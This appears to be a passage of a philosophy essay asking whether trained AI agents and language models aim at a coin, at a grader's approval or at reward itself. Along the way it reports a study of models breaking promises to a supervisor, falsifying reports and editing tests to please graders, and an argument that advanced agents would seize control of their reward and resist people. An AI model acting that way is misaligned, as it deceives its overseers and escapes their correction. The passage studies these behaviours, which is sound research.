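
Carolyn Price and Marc Artiga question whether the clause is consistent with the rest of Neander's theory, and there is some reason to share their doubt. Neander's basic idea is that a state represents what its producer has the function of responding to, and the fixed-screen network has the function of responding to both coins and pixels. To rank one above the other, we have to ask what benefits came from using the state, and those benefits are the basis of the consumer theory.

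Schulte thinks the clause is consistent but sometimes gives the wrong content. Garson retells his example of an insect that turns red when it eats potassium. Suppose toads, which need potassium, have evolved to snap at these insects only when they are red. Selection then favoured the response to red as a means of responding to potassium, so by Neander's clause the toad's state represents potassium. But Neander wanted perceptual contents to be visible features like redness. Similarly, a game could draw coins in gold if a hidden marker says they are worth a reward, and in grey otherwise. Training would favour a response to gold as a means of responding to the marker. The clause, which is meant to keep content from being too near, would then imply that the agent's state represents the coin's being worth a reward rather than its appearance.

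Schulte's own theory relies on perceptual constancy, the ability to keep track of a feature while the sensory input changes. *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?* traces a similar idea to Dretske's early work. In Schulte's example, a toad's cells respond to an object 1 cm tall both when its image covers 2 degrees of the retina and when it covers 32. The object is present in all the normal cases, although no single retinal pattern is. Schulte adds that a state's content should be the least disjunctive of its normal causes, meaning the one least like a list of alternatives joined by "or". If several causes remain, the content should be the most immediate one. On this theory, the content of the potassium insects' state is redness.

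Schulte's theory does not clearly favour the coin for the fixed-screen network. In *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, Balthazar imagines a species whose visual system could recognise an object from many views but whose ancestors only ever saw it from one. The same proximal pattern preceded every past success, so that pattern is as much a normal cause as the object is. The unused capacity for constancy does not favour the object, because functions depend on what happened during selection. The case for the coin is stronger for the three-dimensional network, which had to use that capacity in training.

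The real CoinRun agent is closer to the fixed-screen network than you might expect from its 100,000 training levels. Levels differ in layout and the coin can appear at different places in the image, but the game draws it in much the same way each time. So one proximal property, a coin-shaped patch somewhere on the screen, was present whenever the agent saw a coin.

Balthazar also argues that constancy may not be enough even when the views do vary. In his example, a white surface reflects all the light and a grey one reflects half. In light of intensity 6, they send 6 and 3 units to the eye. When the light dims to 3, they send 3 and 1.5. A visual system that treats the brightest region as white is right both times, although the amounts have changed. But every correct response to white also tracked a proximal property, being the brightest region. If light of intensity 3 then falls on the white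 surface and light of intensity 9 on the grey one, they send 3 and 4.5, and the system takes the grey surface for white. This is an error only if the system's state represents white rather than the brightest region.

The point holds for any network that works out its inner state from the image alone. If $h(o)$ is the activity of some detector for image $o$, and it counts as "on" above a threshold $c$, then the set of images

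$$\{\,o : h(o) > c\,\}$$

is a proximal property that is present every time the detector is on, by definition. No amount of variety in training can remove it. Schulte has to exclude it on the ground that it is a long, disjunctive list of images while the coin is one kind of thing. Garson considers that condition ad hoc, and Balthazar doubts that a relation like being the brightest region is any less natural than a colour.

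The condition still seems reasonable for the three-dimensional network, because the images that count as views of a coin may have nothing simple in common except that coins produce them. For a detector that responds to a small yellow patch, however, the proximal description is as simple as the distal one. On this kind of informational theory, the case for distal content is therefore stronger when the network's visual task was harder, and the visual task in CoinRun was fairly easy.

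### What a network gains from the coin

Millikan answers the problem on the input side without appealing to several senses, constancy or further learning. Light on the retina does not feed a frog, so on her theory the frog's state is about the food and not the light.

But a network doesn't eat, so some other benefit has to take the place of nourishment. The best candidate is whatever led training to keep the network's dispositions. CoinRun gives the reward when its own record shows that the character has touched the coin, without checking the image. Steering by a patch of yellow pixels therefore led to reward only when the patch corresponded to a coin in the game's memory. So the coin is part of what explains the agent's past successes, and the pixels are only how the agent found it.

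This answer depends on where the reward calculation gets its information. Suppose a robot learns to put cups on a shelf, and a program rewards it whenever the robot's camera image appears to show a cup there. A photograph of a cup, held at the right angle, would earn the same reward. If real cups produced all the rewarded images, cups still help explain the robot's success, just as coins do for the CoinRun agent. But here an explanation could stop at the image, because the reward program responded only to the image. The robot's sensor reading is therefore a much stronger candidate for what its goal represents than the CoinRun agent's pixels are, even if the two networks have the same design.

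A follower of Millikan could still say that the goal is about the cup, since the rewarded images Normally came from cups. But the Normal explanation is supposed to be the least detailed one that accounts for the successes, and an explanation in terms of images is less detailed. Engineers could rule out the camera image by calculating the reward from something the robot's camera doesn't control, such as a weight sensor in the shelf, but the sensor's reading would then be a new candidate for what the goal is about.

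### Why the goal might stop short of the reward

If the coin is a better candidate for the agent's goal than the pixels because it explains the reward, the reward itself may seem better still. The reward is causally closer to the weight change, and the weights would have changed in the same way if something other than a coin had produced the reward. A consumer theorist needs a reason to trace the causes of the weight change back past the reward to the coin, and to stop there.

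Biological functions form chains of the same kind. Selection favoured the frog's snap both because it caught food and because the food helped frogs have offspring, yet few people would say that a frog snaps in order to have offspring.

Papineau would stop at the specific function, as he does when he says a desire for water has done its job once the water is in the body. We look for the most immediate effect, counting from the part itself, so the coin comes before the reward even though the reward is nearer to the weight change. If a bug stopped the game from giving rewards, an agent that touched the coin would still have done its job, and something else would have failed.

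It doesn't matter much whether we count the reward calculation as part of the agent. In animals, the mechanisms that respond to rewards are inside the body, but producing the reward signal is still a different job from getting food. Papineau's criterion therefore gives a fairly good reason not to count the reward signal as the goal. But as the case for the coin showed, the criterion can also imply that the goal is an earlier step, such as moving right.

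The criterion remains controversial. Schulte (2019), in *Naturalizing the content of desire*, argues that the standard approach, which identifies a desire's content with a kind of effect it has the function of producing, is deeply problematic. Critics also point to new desires that have no history of selection, such as wanting to bury a broken phone under a magnolia tree. Papineau could reply that people build such desires out of concepts that got their contents in simpler desires and beliefs. If so, an agent that has a concept of reward and can combine its concepts into new desires could want reward, even if getting reward was never the specific function of any of its earlier desires. There is no sign that the CoinRun network has such concepts.

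The comparison with the frog is less reassuring when training rewards several different things. On Millikan's account, the frog's state represents food because nourishment is what its past successes had in common. Suppose an agent earns rewards for coins in some levels, gems in others and keys in the rest, and uses the same inner state to steer towards all of them. The common feature of those successes is that the objects were worth a reward. Reward would then seem to correspond to the frog's nourishment rather than its offspring.

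Nourishment reaches the frog, while the reward never reaches the network. Someone who thinks the agent's goal is the coin could point to this difference, but it's not clear that it matters, since Millikan's theory is about what explains success, not where the benefit goes. A better reply is that "an object worth a reward" is still different from the reward signal. An agent whose goal was to reach such objects would have no reason to change the signal directly, just as a frog that wants food has no reason to want a stomach tube. Still, the more varied the rewarded outcomes are, the harder it is for a consumer-based account to describe the goal without mentioning reward.

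Neander's theory rules out reward as the goal for a simpler reason. An ordinary policy network does not receive its reward as an input, so no detector in it could have responded to reward, and the detector rule therefore excludes reward as the network's goal.

### Two models of where reward comes from

The CoinRun agent has no model of what causes its rewards. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, 2022) considers a much more capable agent, which builds models of how its actions lead to reward and then plans to get as much reward as it can.

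In their example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that says how good the state of the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the camera's image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent's experience fits two models. On the distal model, the reward is the number on the box. On the proximal model, it is the number that the camera sees. These have always been the same, so the two models predict the same rewards. If $D$ is everything the agent has observed so far, then

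$$\frac{P(\text{proximal} \mid D)}{P(\text{distal} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{proximal})}{P(\text{distal})}$$

The evidence leaves the agent with whatever odds it started with.

Unlike the bacteria, this agent can run an experiment. It could put a piece of paper with a 1 on it between the camera and the box. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the most reward it can get without doing this is 0.6 per step, that it has 1,000 steps left, and that it gives the proximal model a probability of only 10%. If that model is correct, the paper gains it 0.4 per step, or 400 in total. If the test reduces its reward by 0.1, the expected gain is $0.1 \times 400 - 0.1$, or 39.9. The test is therefore worth running, and it will show that the proximal model is correct, because the program reads the camera image. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably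 take control of its reward and try to stop people from interfering.

Their argument assumes, among other things, that the agent can think of such hypotheses as well as a person can, that it loses little by testing them, and that it has no strong initial bias towards the distal model. Given those assumptions, the argument is persuasive about an agent that plans to maximise its reward. But such an agent already has that aim and is uncertain about how to achieve it, whereas the question for teleosemantics is whether training with reward gives an agent that aim in the first place. Like the robot with the cups, though, the example shows how much depends on where in the chain the reward program takes its reading.

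### Selected by reward or aiming at reward

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward does not generally become the aim of the agents it trains. Reward strengthens the computations that led up to it. An agent rewarded after noticing a coin and moving towards it becomes more likely to notice coins and move towards them, but the update does not create thoughts about reward where there were none. Turner compares such agents to people who know that a drug would be intensely rewarding but avoid it because of what they already care about. An agent that wanted coins might likewise avoid tampering with its reward, since further training on the altered reward could make it stop wanting coins.

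The policy-gradient formula supports the first part of this claim. Reward only scales the change to the weights, and an agent can learn to get a lot of reward without any state that represents reward. Teleosemantics also supports it, because an effect can explain why training kept a state without being what the state represents. For example, frogs have prey detectors because the detectors helped their ancestors reproduce, but the detectors represent prey, not offspring.

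Turner's argument doesn't show that reward can never become an aim. If an agent had states that represented reward and guided it towards reward, and acting on them brought reward, the same updates would strengthen those states. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris argue that training favours whatever motivations lead to the behaviour it selects, and that very different motivations can do so. An agent might want reward for its own sake, or want some distant outcome and get reward as a means to it. Both agents would score well, so we can't tell which of these an agent wants from the fact that training selected it for high reward.

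On Millikan's account, two agents have different goals if their successes had different explanations. One might have succeeded because its states guided it to reward, and the other because its states guided it to something else that brought reward. Their reward records could be the same, so we have to look at what their states do to tell them apart.

An agent can also represent reward without having it as a goal. MuZero's search can choose good moves only if its model's predictions of reward are roughly right, so on a consumer-based account those predictions describe reward. Engineers built the aim of maximising reward into the search, and no state in the model represents that aim as one of several it could have had. We can reasonably say the whole program is for maximising reward, but it doesn't have reward as a goal in Millikan's sense.

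The best evidence that an agent has reward as its goal would come from separating the reward from everything that used to bring it. Suppose engineers trained an agent that could see its reward displayed on the screen, then stopped rewarding it for coins and put a switch in the level that raised the displayed number. An agent that wanted coins would keep collecting them, while one that wanted reward would look for the switch, at least if it could work out what the switch did. However, an agent that only wanted a higher number on the screen would look for the switch too. We would probably learn little from testing a simple policy network with frozen weights, because it can't work out how the rules have changed. This kind of experiment is much more practical with language models, because they can read a description of how they will be scored.

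## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model is a policy network whose observation is a stretch of text and whose action is the next token, a word or part of a word. Unlike the CoinRun agent, it is trained on a great deal of text about rewards, tests and the companies that train language models. It may therefore have states about its own training, so reward is a more plausible candidate for its goal. But its training comes in stages with different standards of success, so a theory that derives content from history must specify which part of that history determines content.

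### The stages of training

In the first stage, pretraining, developers give the model the beginning of an existing text and adjust its weights to make the actual next token more probable. For a token $x_t$ that follows the text $x_{<t}$, the change is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The pretraining update is the policy-gradient update with every return fixed at 1 and a human writer's word in place of the model's own action. The model's output doesn't affect its next input. On Butlin's view, pretraining therefore doesn't produce an agent, just as AlexNet's training didn't.

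The second stage trains the model to produce text that *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) describes as "in some sense desirable". Commonly, people rate or compare the model's responses, developers train another network, called a reward model, to predict these judgments, and its predictions serve as the reward. In a further stage, which has become central for models that reason and write code, the reward comes from an automatic grader, such as a program that runs the model's code and checks whether it passes a set of tests.

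The candidates for the model's goal resemble those in CoinRun. The intended goal is to benefit the user, for example by writing a program that works. A proxy is approval, the grader's verdict that the response is good. The third candidate is the score, the number that training uses to change the weights. If the grader is accurate, a good response brings about all three.

### Which stage gives a state its function

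A penguin's wings descend from wings that selection shaped for flight, but for a long time selection has kept them because they are good for swimming. It seems natural to say that swimming is now their function. Peter Godfrey-Smith has defended a "modern history" theory that gives this result, on which a trait's functions are the effects that explain why selection has maintained it recently, regardless of how it first arose.

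Suppose a model acquires a state in pretraining that is active when a text contains a factual mistake. The state helps the model predict that someone in the text will object. Later, raters mark down answers with mistakes, and reinforcement learning connects the same state to the model's choice of words, so that the model avoids mistakes. If the state's origin fixes its function, its function is to help predict objections. On the modern-history view, its function is to keep mistakes out of answers, or at least the mistakes that raters notice.

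This case is much closer to Dretske's bird than CoinRun was, because reinforcement learning recruits a detector that already works instead of building one.

The modern-history view needs some adjustment for networks. An animal's useless traits tend to decay as mutations accumulate, so selection has probably maintained any complex trait that lasts. Weights do not mutate, so a state that makes no difference to any reward in the last stage of training may stay as it was, and it would be strange if it lost its function for that reason. It seems better to judge a state's function by the latest training in which feedback depended on what the state did.

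Developers also often penalise a model for moving too far from the earlier version. The training objective is then something like

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. A state can survive this stage because it earns reward or because losing it would make the model's text less like what it wrote before. In the second case, even recent training preserves the state for its contribution to imitating earlier text.

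The reinforcement learning stages matter more than pretraining for most of a language model's goals, because the model's own choices have consequences there. Pretraining matters more for what the model's states describe, which is the subject of most philosophical work on language models.

### Words, beliefs or the world

*Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* (Mallory, 2026) applies a consumer-based theory to one algorithm that turns words into lists of numbers, called embeddings. An earlier talk of the same title, announced by Umeå University, concerned Word2Vec, which adjusts each word's embedding until it is useful for predicting which words occur together. The mechanism that makes these predictions is the natural choice of consumer. It succeeds when the embedding fits the way people use the word, so the embedding of "frog" describes the contexts in which the word appears, not frogs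 themselves.

Mallory treats Word2Vec embeddings as pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe and direct, and says that they describe facts about contexts. He also argues that they follow a mapping rule, since a change from one embedding to another corresponds to a change in what is represented. But Word2Vec is a simple system that isn't later trained by reward. Its embeddings may direct a prediction, which is very different from directing an agent towards an outcome.

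Mallory's *Representation in LLMs* argues that language models have several kinds of representation, including directions in the space of a network's activity and distances between patterns of activity. It also distinguishes what the weights store from what the network's temporary activity represents. This distinction is useful for describing a model's goals, because a model can take on a new task in each conversation while its weights stay the same.

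*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 ICML paper, similarly argues that the states of a pretrained model represent statistics about which words occur together. It adds that fine-tuning, the further training that follows, redirects these states towards human beliefs. A consumer-based theorist might agree, because the rewarded answers are the ones that raters believed. For example, if raters share a mistaken belief about a historical date, an answer that repeats the mistake receives a higher reward than the correct one.

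Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model's states can represent the world itself. On their account, a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and was selected for carrying it. Text can supply the information because the people who wrote it were in contact with the things they wrote about. Humans, too, depend on other people's reports for most of what they know about quarks or ancient cities.

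They support this with a thought experiment in which millions of people have an implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything they perceive and do over their lifetimes. A network trained to predict these recordings learns from sights, sounds and movements, but its contact with the world is no more direct than a language model's, because it too learns only from records of people's lives. Adding a camera is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to give a model's states content about the world.

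Their main case of selection is fine-tuning for factual accuracy, where success depends on how things are. More tentatively, they think training on prediction alone may be enough in tightly constrained domains such as board games. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) describes the best-known example, a network trained only on lists of Othello moves. Probes could read from its activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. A state that tracks the board helps the network predict legal moves because the board determines which moves are legal.

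Cojocariu objects that in fine-tuning the human raters have the connection to the world, and the model's connection is only derived from theirs. The objection seems right about mistakes that raters share. It is weaker where raters check the answers, because the facts then help explain which answers they reward, just as cups in front of the camera helped explain the shelf robot's rewards. It is weaker still for automatic graders that run a program, because the score can depend on the program's behaviour without depending on anyone's beliefs about it.

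Accuracy in general is also not enough to explain the content of a particular state. As *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) points out, a teleosemanticist needs functions directed at particular things in the world, and representations of those things that help perform those functions. Rewarding true answers favors tracking many things, but we would still have to show that training selected a particular state because it tracked frogs.

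None of these arguments assigns a language model a goal. Goldstein and Levinstein come closest, because they ask about desires as well as representations. They hold that training is enough like natural selection for teleosemantics to apply, and that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing training error. They see no reason why it should matter that gradient descent, unlike genetic mutation, does not make changes at random. They conclude that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether the models have desires. The models' behavior in games suggests plans, but it does not settle whether their outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals.

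Showing that a language model trained by reinforcement learning has goals would not establish which goals it has. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model with such an unusual history may track features that matter for prediction or reward but don't match the categories people use. An automatic grader's standards could be one such feature.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

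In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. They used four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. These came from successive points in a reinforcement-learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

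They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A simple test would be to mention a grader in the prompt. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), their shorter account of the work, a user asks a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt shows a grader that rewards even numbers. The model answers 4. But models often recognise such a prompt as a test. One reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that, so its answer can't show whom it was trying to please.

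The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training. They had a language model write thousands of memos, articles and other documents that treated some false claim as true, such as that OpenAI's graders prefer single quotation marks in code. They then trained the checkpoints to predict these documents. The documents described what graders and other parties prefer, but not how AI models respond, so the checkpoints could not pass the test by imitation.

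Even this leaves an ambiguity. If a model starts using single quotes after learning that the grader likes them, it may have concluded that users like them too. So each model learned about two parties with opposite preferences, and a second copy learned the reverse. Suppose the first copy has learned that the grader prefers some feature and the other party prefers the alternative. If $p$ is how often its code has the feature, and $q$ is how often the second copy's code has it, the measure is the difference between the two rates in logits, or logarithms of the odds:

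$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A positive value means the model agrees with the grader. The logit scale keeps the effect visible even when a feature is already very common or very rare.

The experiment used three neutral features of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional European laws. Combining each feature with every pair of parties, in both directions, gave 36 trained copies of each checkpoint. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever party opposed it. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on some others, including a set of realistic programming exercises.

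The most striking result involved honesty. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can't complete the task without it. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in logits |
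|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the belief that changed its behaviour was that the grader rewards honesty. A second evaluation, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the largest gaps favoured the party each version was trained to please, but on the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until it cheated by editing the tests. On one feature, its average gap in the grader's favour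 was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

These checks make it likely that the method measures something real about whom a model tries to please. The evidence that reinforcement learning increases the measured effect is narrower, because it comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers considered whether later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents, but found that this did not adequately explain the rise.

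### Why varied training may favour reward

In CoinRun, varying the coin's position made reaching the end of the level a weaker proxy, because in some levels the agent was then rewarded for reaching the coin and not the end. Adding more kinds of task cannot separate approval from reward in the same way, because a model that correctly works out what each grader wants will score well on every task.

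It may even favor approval. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if such reasoning is very rare at the start. Højmark and colleagues give a related reason to expect more reward-seeking as training continues: working out what the grader prefers is a general strategy that scores well in many environments.

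As a rough illustration, suppose training makes 2,000 updates, each in one environment, and each update multiplies the weight of any strategy that worked there by 1.01. With only one environment, a special trick for it and the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards grow equally fast, so a trick that starts with a million times the weight keeps that advantage. If the same updates are split equally among ten environments, each with its own trick, each trick gets 200 updates and grows about sevenfold. The general strategy gets all 2,000 and grows about 440 million times, so it ends up with roughly 60 times the weight of any one trick, even if each trick started with the same million-fold advantage.

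Varied training tasks make reward-seeking spread, and on a consumer-based theory they also affect its content. As with the agent rewarded for coins, gems and keys, a model's successes in writing code, answering questions and solving puzzles may have little in common except that a grader approved of them.

### User's benefit, approval or score

Suppose a late checkpoint contains a state that in effect represents the grader as preferring single quotes, and later processing uses this state to choose quotation marks. If training kept arrangements of this kind, it did so because the choices earned reward when such states matched what the grader actually rewarded. On Millikan's account, the state therefore represents the grader's standard. It did not also have to match what users wanted, because the update would have been the same if users had wanted something different from what the grader rewarded.

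The same history is also a strong reason to count approval as the goal. By acting on its beliefs about graders, the model got its answers approved, and the user benefited only where the grader checked for that benefit. Papineau's criterion also supports approval over the score, because other parts of the training system turn the verdict into a number and change the weights. But this result applies to only one disposition. The same model may have other states that training kept because they led to working programs, and the goal of those states could be the user's benefit, or at least a working program.

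Millikan's stricter rule also requires a state that represents approval as one of several possible goals. The aim of pleasing the grader could instead be built into how the model uses its beliefs, as the aim of getting boxes onto targets was built into the Sokoban network's planning. The best evidence for an explicit goal may be the reasoning that these models write before they answer. In one transcript, which the researchers say they picked for effect, a late checkpoint considers how its work will be graded, decides to complete the task, makes the promise and breaks it. Such sentences have a producer and a consumer in the model, and the model could have written different ones.

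The goal a model writes in its reasoning may not be the one that guides its action. Højmark and colleagues warn that the reasoning often does not clearly match what the model does next. They also report Anthropic's finding that steering Claude Fable 5's internal activity against a representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is good evidence that the model uses the representation, but it does not yet show that the representation is directive, because a model could need information about its grader for other purposes.

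Less follows from the informational theories about what the model wants. Neander's definition does not cover beliefs and desires, and the detector rule concerns states that steer an agent towards whatever sets them off. The grader's verdict comes after the answer, so it cannot set off the state that produced the answer. The grader's standard exists beforehand and can leave traces in the text, such as a test file. A state could therefore have the function of responding to that standard, but not to the user's later benefit, or to the score unless training showed the model its scores. This means approval can be part of what the model's states describe, but it does not settle what the model wants. The problem of distal content also returns, since the state may be about the test file and not the standard behind it.

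Dretske's reinforcement rule gives the simplest answer, that the model's goal is what reinforced it, either the high score or whatever earned it. In the experiment, though, the early and late checkpoints behaved very differently when their beliefs about the grader changed. The same kind of reward reinforced both, so the rule misses this difference. On a theory based on deployment functions, the model's function is to help its users, and it fails when it sides with the grader against them. But this describes the model's purpose for people rather than the aim behind its choice.

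### Sensitivity and content

The experiment measures what a model's behaviour depends on. Millikan's and Neander's theories can both accept that the late checkpoint's behaviour depends heavily on its beliefs about the grader, so the result favours neither. It counts against explaining that checkpoint's honesty as a fixed habit, and it shows that approval can guide the model against the apparent wishes of its developers. The same belief about the grader can affect quotation marks, loops and promises, so the disposition also does well on Ward's test, which requires an outcome separable from any one behaviour.

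The experiment cannot show whether the model's behaviour follows approval or the score, because the documents described a grader that gives higher scores to answers it prefers. A further experiment could describe a fault that records high scores for answers the grader judges to be bad. If the model then gave bad answers, we would know that its behaviour follows the score. A consumer-based theorist could still say that the model's goal is approval and that it has always treated the score as a sign of approval, just as one could say that the CoinRun agent wants the coin and looks for it in the wrong place.

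The method also raises a problem for the modern-history view. Every tested model was last trained to predict false documents. If only this latest stage counted, the states shaped by reinforcement learning would now have the function of predicting memos about quotation marks. But the experiment is informative only if those states still do what the earlier training fitted them to do. So "recent history" has to mean the recent history of how the state itself contributed to success, not simply whatever training came last.

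The measure also doesn't distinguish wanting approval for its own sake from wanting it as a means, for example to stop further training from changing the model. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible as classic reward-seeking, in which a model wants high reward in the current episode. On Millikan's account, both models could have a state directed at approval, but in one of them a further goal would have produced that state. If they learned that a grader's verdicts no longer affect their weights, the model that wants approval for its own sake should keep trying to please the grader, while one that wanted approval only to avoid being changed would have no reason to.
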